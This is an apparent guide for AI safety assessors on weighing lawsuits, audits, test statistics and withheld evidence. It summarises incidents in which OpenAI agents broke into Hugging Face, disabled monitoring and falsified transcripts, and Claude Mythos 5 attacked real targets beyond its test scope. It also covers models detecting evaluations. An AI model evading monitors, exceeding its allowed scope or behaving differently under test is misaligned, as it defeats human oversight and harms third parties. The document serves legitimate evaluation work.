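Suppose an allegation has an even chance of being true, and courts dismiss 70% of false claims of this type but also 60% of true ones, because plaintiffs can't get the evidence. A dismissal then lowers the probability that the allegation is true only from 50% to about 46%.

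The reason a judge dismisses a claim can matter much more than the dismissal itself. In the General Motors case, investors complained that the company's subsidiary Cruise called its cars "fully driverless" although humans could assist them remotely. The judge dismissed that claim because the companies had consistently disclosed the remote operators, which partly clears them. According to Pao and colleagues, a claim about "Level 4 autonomy", which means roughly the same thing, survived because the judge could not yet tell whether the cars met the technical criteria, and neither decision established how well the cars drove.

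Settlements need the same care. A company may settle to avoid legal fees, bad publicity or a small chance of an enormous loss, and it usually admits nothing. The timing of a settlement helps a little in interpreting it. Cen and colleagues report that when courts compelled disclosure, clear flaws in a system often led to settlement. An assessor therefore has more reason to ask for a developer's test logs if the developer settled the week after a judge ordered it to produce them than if it settled in the first month of the case.

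### Insiders who give no details

Assessors can also give too much weight to a complaint, particularly one that quotes an anonymous insider. Investors accused Tesla of exaggerating what its self-driving technology could do, and cited a confidential witness who said the company's autopilot department "absolutely" knew the statements were exaggerations. In September 2024 a federal judge in California found the witness's claim too vague to show that Elon Musk's statements were false or misleading, and dismissed the investors' claims. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2025.

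Three former employees of GitLab, a software company, did no better in 2025, because they said its AI features fell short without identifying which features underperformed or how. By contrast, the judge in the GigaCloud case largely credited confidential witnesses from the company's IT and supply-chain staff, who supported a claim that its "complex AI software" was really manual computation that took 100 IT employees to maintain. An assessor could check that claim by asking for a staff list.

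Assessors can fairly demand details from insiders. Cen and colleagues have shown how hard details are to get, but their point applies mainly to outsiders. Somebody who worked in Tesla's autopilot department should be able to describe a test, a meeting or a date, so vagueness counts against an insider's claim more than a customer's.

The appeals court's reasoning on intent also limits what an assessor can infer from Tesla's win. Tesla had warned that its technology was complex and changeable, and the court held that these warnings undermined any inference that fraud explained its missed deadlines. AI developers regularly publish warnings about their own technology. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer could mislead people about its progress and still be hard to sue.

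### Two ways of scoring unresolved cases

Accountants have to assess lawsuits before they end. US accounting rules sort loss contingencies (possible future losses, such as damages in a pending case) into three levels. A loss is probable if it is likely, remote if the chance is slight, and reasonably possible if it falls in between. A company must record a probable loss in its accounts if it can reasonably estimate the amount. It must describe a reasonably possible loss in the notes and either estimate the amount or state that it cannot. It can usually leave out a remote loss.

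The rules attach no percentages to these words. Accountants tend to take "probable" to mean well above 50%, whereas international accounting rules use "more likely than not".

These levels measure the chance of losing money, not the chance that an allegation is true. A loss is probable if a developer plans to pay $20 million to end a false accusation, but it may be remote if the developer did what the plaintiff claims and the plaintiff sued too late. The company makes this judgement, though auditors review it. Investors have complained that companies say too little until just before they settle. In 2008 and 2010, the board that sets the rules proposed requiring more disclosure. Companies objected that this would show their opponents how much they expected to pay, and the board dropped the project in 2012.

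Investors use controversy ratings to spot companies with serious problems. MSCI defines a controversy as a situation in which a company allegedly does damage, so an allegation is enough to open a case. Its analysts grade each case from minor to very severe, and record whether the company was directly involved and whether the case is ongoing, partly concluded or concluded. The results feed into a score from 0 to 10 and a coloured flag. A red flag generally means an ongoing, very severe case in which the company was directly involved.

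Sustainalytics, a ratings firm owned by Morningstar, sorts controversies into five categories, from low to severe, according to their effect on people or the environment and the risk to the company. It also gives an outlook, much as a credit rating agency does. The category alone doesn't distinguish an accusation from a court's finding, so readers have to check the written commentary.

An AI safety assessor should label a case's status separately, as MSCI does, but should not copy MSCI's scoring. MSCI treats an ongoing case as worse than an otherwise similar concluded one, which makes sense for investors worried about the next fine. But a company's score can then improve once a court has confirmed what it did. In a safety rating, a verdict against a developer should count for more than a pending case because it makes the misconduct more certain.

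Controversy ratings mostly describe how much harm is at stake, and accounting rules deal with how a dispute will probably end. Neither shows how likely the allegation is to be true. An assessor should record the severity, the stage of the case and the probability that the allegation is true separately, as in "severe, complaint only, 20% to 40% likely", which is much more informative than a single number or an orange flag.

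### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta accuses the company of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. He is asking the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices, surrender any profits from them, and each pay $2,500 for every proven violation.

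OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* pleads all its facts on information and belief. Some of them are still well supported because OpenAI published them. The company has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face and, as Boone notes, reported in October that agents running inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An assessor can rely on those admissions whatever happens in court. The class action over the same break-in repeats the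 central facts, so it shouldn't count as further confirmation.

The most valuable new claim is Bonta's statement that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, by the complaint's count, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI very likely made some admission of this kind, because Bonta would look foolish if the company could produce a letter showing it hadn't. But "lost control" may be his phrase, not OpenAI's, and the two counts may use different definitions. The larger one might include, for example, an agent that briefly opened a file it shouldn't have. An assessor should ask OpenAI for the list of incidents and the definition behind each count.

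The accusations about what OpenAI knew are much less well supported. Bonta alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, put growth ahead of safety, and "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a warning is a very different failure from missing one, and only internal messages or testimony would show which happened.

Bonta's office may not have many of OpenAI's internal messages. It served a subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later. Bonta says that by then OpenAI had supplied only some publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. If Bonta is right, his complaint lacks most of what usually makes a regulator's charge more credible than a private plaintiff's.

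Even a win for California might not establish intentional deception, because under the Unfair Competition Law a business practice can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to mislead the public, even if nobody intended it to. A loss might reveal equally little, since a judge could decide that public nuisance law does not cover AI testing without ruling on the facts.

The case was less than three weeks old on December 5, and there were no reports of a ruling. For now, it justifies detailed questions and a notice of review for any rating that relied on OpenAI's public count of incidents, but not a finding that OpenAI lied.

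### The Pentagon's designations of Anthropic

Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could lawfully label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on February 27, 2026 that the company was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

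On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a hearing, and that the designation had no adequate basis. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that it wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged.

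The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Since the two designations rest on different laws, the courts could have reached different outcomes without contradicting each other. But the judges also disagreed about the Constitution, with Lin finding a violation and the majority in Washington finding none.

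On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. That prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018.

| Court document | What it establishes about safety | What it does not establish |
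| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals court's refusal to suspend the designation, April 8 | Nothing | Whether Claude poses any risk |
| Lin's summary judgment, August 27 | The government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, and nobody disputes that Anthropic has no backdoor into deployed versions | That Claude is safe, since every such model might be risky |
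| Appeals court's opinion, September 25 | The Pentagon had enough support, in the majority's view, to treat Claude as a risk | That the judges tested Claude or found it more dangerous than its rivals |
| Anthropic's petition for rehearing, October 13 | Nothing; it is one side's legal argument | Whether the majority was wrong |

The table includes the April order because a headline about it could easily mislead readers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military buys AI during a war.

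Judges' remarks in a hearing are not findings either. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box", descriptions that would fit any large AI model.

Assessors should read the rulings themselves where they can. The Clearinghouse is a careful academic project, but according to its summary, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that Anthropic did meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. That would be an odd reason to dissent, so the summary is probably missing a "not". Anyone who copied the line would report that all three judges agreed on the point.

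Neither ruling is a good reason to change Claude's safety rating. Lin's list of undisputed facts is more useful evidence, and most of it comes from Anthropic's own sworn statements. Anthropic's limits on military use are purely contractual. The company cannot enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. The version for national-security users scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the system cannot block anything. An assessor that gave Anthropic credit for restricting military use should say that the restriction depends on the customer honoring the contract. These facts also make it more believable that Anthropic could not tell whether its model had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab.

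## Establishing a finding by testing and investigation

Courts rarely decide whether an AI model is safe, so an assessor that wants a verified finding usually has to establish it through its own tests or investigation. In the case of the former employee who says that a developer left failed tests out of a safety report, the March logs might show two failures. The assessor should then check that the logs are complete and unaltered, and rerun the tests in case the testing software was broken. It should also confirm that the logs and the report cover the same model, and compare the logs with the published text. Together, these checks would verify that the developer omitted two failed tests.

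### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors of company accounts work to two standard levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor tests enough records to give a positive opinion, such as that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Limited assurance takes much less work, mostly questioning managers and checking whether the figures look plausible. The auditor then states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. An auditor who had hardly looked could truthfully say the same, so readers need to know how much work the auditor did.

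In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues extended this idea to AI developers by proposing four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call the lowest level limited assurance.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with some safety filters switched off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
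| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any relevant employee or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
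| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are loose guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers. They considered AAL-1 achievable at the time, but thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 would need heavy investment and might become possible in 2027.

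The two lower levels are better at catching mistakes than lies. AAL-1 auditors take a company's statements largely at face value. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. If the stakes were very high, even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who believed the company would exploit any chance to cheat.

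Suppose a developer ran 400 internal tests and left two failures out of its report. An AAL-2 auditor who picked 20 of the tests at random would have only about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the failures. An auditor who had heard from the former employee could ask for every biosecurity log from March and probably find both. A specific allegation can therefore take much less work to verify than a developer's whole testing programme, because the auditor knows where to look.

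### What a clean result proves

Testers often report that a model did nothing wrong in some number of runs. If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

After 300 clean runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate would still pass all 300 runs about 5% of the time. If customers gave it a million similar tasks, it would fail at around 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

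The bound is the failure rate above which so many clean runs would be surprising. It is not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be zero. It also does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the test.

A failure is much more informative than a clean run. One genuine failure proves that the model can fail, even if the other 299 runs were clean, but learning how often it fails takes many more runs.

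### Why the true uncertainty is usually larger

The 3/n bound accounts only for chance in a fair test, and AI tests are often unfair in ways that make a model look safer. For example, the runs may not be independent. Thirty prompts repeated ten times each are less informative than 300 different prompts. Runs can also affect each other directly. Before the Hugging Face break-in, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged thousands of messages.

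A tester may also fail to draw out what the model can do. Drawing out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools, many more attempts or further training. An AAL-1 auditor has a few weeks for it, while a determined criminal may have a year. If 300 clumsy attempts to get help with a weapon all fail, the resulting bound on the success rate applies only to attempts of that quality.

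Some models recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only about 30 of the 300 runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%. If it recognises every test, there is no useful bound. Testers seldom know how many of their tests a model recognises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

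The tested system may also differ from the one in use. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers run many models at once, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, and that a new filter setting or tool can change how the same model behaves. They propose that each audit conclusion name the model version and safety settings it depends on, and expire when those change materially. The tested model can also look worse than the product, because evaluators often switch off safeguards to see what would happen if those safeguards failed.

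*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, illustrates several of these limits. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found "no confirmed instances". But two of the models often refused to do the research. Refusals shouldn't count towards n as clean runs, because the model never had the chance to sabotage anything. UK AISI also warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the study's method might not catch this.

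### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how its agents had behaved during the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR researchers and one from Redwood found in six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

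They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They were less certain about motive, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the agents' test was scored.

Much of the work went into finding out whether the records were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. That method was bound to over-represent agents that took part in the attack. After the investigators noted the gaps in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, some of which they already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the agents in their files had written well over 95% of the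 messages, and that they had a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. (Even if they had traced all 100, the 3/n bound would have allowed for about 3% of messages from agents they had missed.)

Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR says it cannot rule out that the model lied in some of its analysis. An automated search found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, but it missed several cases that the investigators came across, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher.

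METR estimates that the analysis also used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit, so their range may be too low for incidents on this scale.

METR separates what it checked from what OpenAI told it. It writes "OpenAI stated" or "OpenAI attested" where it relied on the company, for instance on whether the transcripts were unredacted. It could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut that model down. It also could not rule out that agents had altered the message record before OpenAI copied it, though it thought a material change unlikely.

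OpenAI also chose the dates and could redact non-public information. The agreed period began on June 26, but nearly every transcript the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the analysis covered a shorter period, only July 7 to July 13. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the origins of the behaviour in training.

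On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to this narrow scope and to using a model involved in the incident to investigate it. One reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, since METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next investigation. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

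These pressures could lead investigators who want to stay on good terms with a company to leave a problem out, but they are unlikely to lead them to invent 700 attackers. The report is therefore strong evidence of the misconduct it describes, but weak evidence that nothing else went wrong. An assessor could use it to justify qualifying or lowering a rating that assumed OpenAI could contain its agents, but not to decide whether managers had ignored warnings, as California alleges.

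### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

In late July 2026, agents in UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations took actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. UK AISI investigated by reviewing 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

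Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 36%. But for this test, UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off, so the rate is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would see.

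The logs established what the model had done. To learn why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran it again. They studied the model's reasoning during the task and separately asked it what the task allowed. Mythos 5 frequently decided that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5.

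Replaying an incident can show whether it was a fluke, and changing one detail at a time can show which details matter. In one variation reported in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the researchers told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, and this did not reduce the rate of attacks. That result makes an innocent misunderstanding a less convincing explanation for the attacks.

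In a replay, the model is right to think its targets are simulated, whereas in the original incident it was wrong. A developer could therefore dismiss bad behaviour in a replay as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence anyway. This seems right for Mythos 5, because the model had already acted on the same poor reasoning when the people were real. They add, more cautiously, that invalid justifications "could" make models harder to monitor.

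Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said that they were being tested. The attack rate alone is not enough to tell whether they are safer or just better at recognising tests.

UK AISI had an interest in blaming the model, because that draws attention away from its own decision to enable internet access. Anthropic had the opposite interest, yet it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Their agreement makes the finding more credible, although both studied the same original transcripts. An assessor could publish the finding that Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in testing, and could lower a rating based on the assumption that it wouldn't. Neither investigation shows that Anthropic deceived anyone.

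### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument combines eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

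In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

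Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

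The review supports leaving a rating of those particular models unchanged, but it doesn't support citing Anthropic's report as proof that they are safe. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough harm, the rating should be reconsidered when Anthropic builds a more capable one, since that reason will no longer apply.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. The review can hardly rank higher, because the reviewers had only the company's own account to work from.

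METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026). Anthropic shared a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them can't prove that better access changed METR's verdict.

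### Finding a problem, finding none and ruling one out

An assessor that reports "we found a problem" needs good evidence only of the problem. METR did not need every transcript to establish that hundreds of agents had attacked Hugging Face. Once an assessor confirms a problem, it has enough evidence to publish the facts and, if the problem is serious, to downgrade the developer, but not enough to accuse the developer of deception.

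Finding no problem is much weaker evidence that none exists if the search could easily have missed one. Suppose an allegation is 30% likely to be true before a search that never raises false alarms, and the search finds nothing. The table applies the earlier example's thresholds of 20% for a notice of review and 2% for a private inquiry.

| Chance that the search would catch a real problem | Probability that the allegation is still true | What the assessor can do |
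| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 28% | Keep the notice of review |
| 50% | 18% | Lift the notice but keep asking questions |
| 90% | 4% | Keep asking questions |
| 96% | 1.7% | Close the inquiry |

Before an assessor publicly clears a developer, it needs to be able to say "we can rule one out", and only the last row comes close to that. At 18%, the assessor could fairly say only that the allegation was probably untrue. For a problem that could be catastrophic, the earlier example put the threshold for an inquiry at 0.2%. To get below that, the search would have to catch a real problem more than 99.5% of the time. Few tests of AI models are that reliable, and when one is, its designers can seldom prove it.

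Anthropic learned how much the last two statements can differ when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, and Anthropic discovered the omission while assembling files for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

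The wider search found all four known incidents, which is mildly reassuring. But a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. An assessor could report that Anthropic had searched widely and found four serious incidents, but not that only four had occurred.

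## When the developer withholds evidence

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it owned them. An outside assessor has to ask for records, and the developer can say no.

Suppose the assessor in the running example asks for the March test logs and the developer refuses. The assessor still doesn't know whether the model failed the tests, but its readers are waiting for a conclusion. The assessor has six main options, which it can combine.

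| Response | What the assessor might write | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow the conclusion | "We assessed only the public model" | The assessor can still answer a smaller question properly |
| Qualify it | "The safety report appears accurate, except that we could not check the March biosecurity tests" | The gap affects one part of the conclusion |
| Decline to give one | "We could not get enough evidence to say whether the report is accurate" | The gap affects the whole conclusion |
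| Withdraw an earlier one | "Readers should no longer rely on our June rating" | The old conclusion depended on evidence now in doubt |
| Draw an adverse inference | "The refusal makes us think the allegation more likely" | The refusal has no convincing innocent explanation |
| Publish the refusal | "We asked for the logs on October 3, and the developer declined on October 10" | Nearly always, unless it would expose a source |

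Narrowing the conclusion is the easiest of these to misuse. A report on the public model can be accurate and still leave readers unaware that the assessor asked for internal logs and didn't get them. So an assessor that narrows its conclusion should normally report the refusal too. It needs no further proof of the refusal because it witnessed it.

An assessor that declines to give a conclusion should explain why. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in February 2026 Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who read only that line might suspect Anthropic of withholding something. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo declined because the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made Apollo doubt it could learn much without long further experiments.

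### Limitations of scope in financial auditing

Financial auditors call missing evidence a limitation of scope. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, they consider whether the unchecked items could contain a material error, one large enough to affect readers' decisions. They also consider whether such errors could be pervasive, undermining the accounts as a whole.

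If the possible errors are material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of whatever the auditor could not check. This might happen if the auditor could not visit one foreign warehouse. If the possible errors are both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer, stating that they have no opinion on the accounts. A company that had lost most of its sales records would probably get a disclaimer.

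The same distinction applies to AI. If a developer withholds a few biosecurity logs, an assessor can still give a broad safety rating with a stated exception. If it withholds every internal test, a qualified rating would mislead readers, because the exception would cover nearly everything they wanted to know.

When managers cause a gap in the evidence, ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor must resign where this is practical and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. The US standard, AS 3105 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives more weight to who caused the gap. The auditor should ordinarily disclaim if the client imposed a significant restriction, but a qualified opinion may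 be enough if a fire destroyed records the auditor needed.

The SEC generally won't accept a company's accounts when the auditor has qualified or disclaimed the opinion for lack of evidence, so American companies have a strong reason to avoid either outcome. An AI developer that withholds evidence from its assessor seldom faces a comparable penalty.

Brundage and colleagues draw on financial auditing for much of their proposal, including an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. But the auditing standards give only limited support to adverse inference. An auditor can give an adverse opinion, which sounds similar, only after finding evidence that the accounts are wrong, and missing documents are not enough, no matter who withheld them.

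Financial auditing standards support becoming more suspicious when managers withhold evidence. ISA 705 notes that a restriction imposed by managers may affect the auditor's view of the risk of fraud. If managers won't let the auditor write to a customer to confirm a figure, ISA 505, which covers confirmations from outside parties such as banks and customers, requires the auditor to ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid, and reconsider the risk of fraud. An AI assessor can therefore cite financial auditing as a precedent for raising its estimate that something is wrong, or for checking more, but not for publishing a finding of deception based on a refusal.

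The US auditing standard AS 2905 covers the situation closest to the assessor's. It applies when an auditor has signed off on a company's accounts and then learns of facts that already existed when it signed off and might have changed its opinion. If the client won't help check the information, the auditor can tell regulators and known readers that it has received information the client has not helped to substantiate, and that they should no longer rely on the audit report if the information is true. The auditor must first believe that the accounts are likely to be misleading, but need not give details. An AI assessor could use almost the same wording to withdraw a rating.

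### When a refusal counts against the developer

Courts have used adverse inference for centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury to assume that the jewel was of the best quality unless the goldsmith produced it. The inference was strong because the goldsmith could easily have produced the jewel, and showing that it was of poor quality would have saved him money.

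Many refusals by AI developers are hard to interpret because test logs can contain instructions for making a weapon, customers' private data, trade secrets, or confidential legal advice. How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on how often an innocent developer would refuse the same request. Suppose an allegation has a 30% chance of being true before the request, and a guilty developer would refuse 90% of the time. If an innocent developer would refuse just as often, a refusal leaves the probability at 30%. If an innocent developer would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises it to about 79%.

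| Situation | Chance that an innocent developer refuses | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The logs are cheap to share and would clear the developer | 10% | 9 | 79% |
| The developer could let someone read them on site | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| The logs contain real security or legal hazards | 80% | 1.1 | 33% |

Under the thresholds worked out earlier, the first two rows would justify a downgrade and the last only a notice of review. But nobody has measured how often innocent developers refuse. If the 10% in the first row were 20%, the result would fall from 79% to 66%. The assessor should therefore be cautious about a downgrade that depends mainly on a refusal, and should explain why it rejected the developer's reasons.

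A developer's other answers help to separate these cases. If it shares the logs for February and April but refuses those for March, a general policy of secrecy can't be the reason. If it refuses every request from every assessor, the refusal is weak evidence about March in particular. (It may still deserve a low grade for transparency. Otherwise, refusing everything would be a good way to hide one bad month.)

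Lost evidence needs different treatment from withheld evidence. Under a rule in force since 2015, US federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. An engineer who deletes old logs to save storage may be careless, but the deletion shows little about what the logs contained. Deleting them the day after the assessor asks for them is much more suspicious.

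Assessors shouldn't assume that readers will treat missing evidence as a warning. Film studios sometimes keep a film from critics until it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in 2012 that these films earned 10% to 30% more than otherwise similar films that critics had seen in advance, apparently because audiences didn't take the missing reviews as a warning. Leaving a table cell blank when a developer withholds evidence may help the developer in the same way.

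### Answering the developer's reasons for refusing

If the developer withholds evidence because it is confidential, the assessor can offer to examine it in a way that keeps it confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The developer can also redact customers' names or dangerous technical details. The assessor should ask the developer to explain each redaction and, if possible, see a random sample of the originals.

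An intermediary whom both sides trust, perhaps a retired judge or another audit firm, can read the logs and answer one agreed question, such as whether the model failed two biosecurity tests in March. METR played a similar role when it read the examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model summarise material too sensitive to share, though METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that this can introduce many errors.

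Some technical methods reduce how much the assessor has to trust the developer. The developer can compute a hash of the logs, a short code that would come out different if anyone altered them, and give it to the assessor. The assessor can't read the logs from the hash, but can use it later to check that they haven't changed. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods for evaluating a model while protecting both sides' secrets. Assessors need secrecy too, because a developer that saw their test questions could train its model to pass.

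Offers to view evidence under tighter security are useful even if the developer turns them down. A developer that refuses to email its logs may be worried about theft, but that explanation is much less convincing if it also refuses to let two people read them in its own office. Even when the assessor does get to see secret evidence, readers have to trust a conclusion they can't check.

### The dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI

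Apollo Research and OpenAI announced a pilot on November 16, 2026, in which a team of six would work inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team would investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

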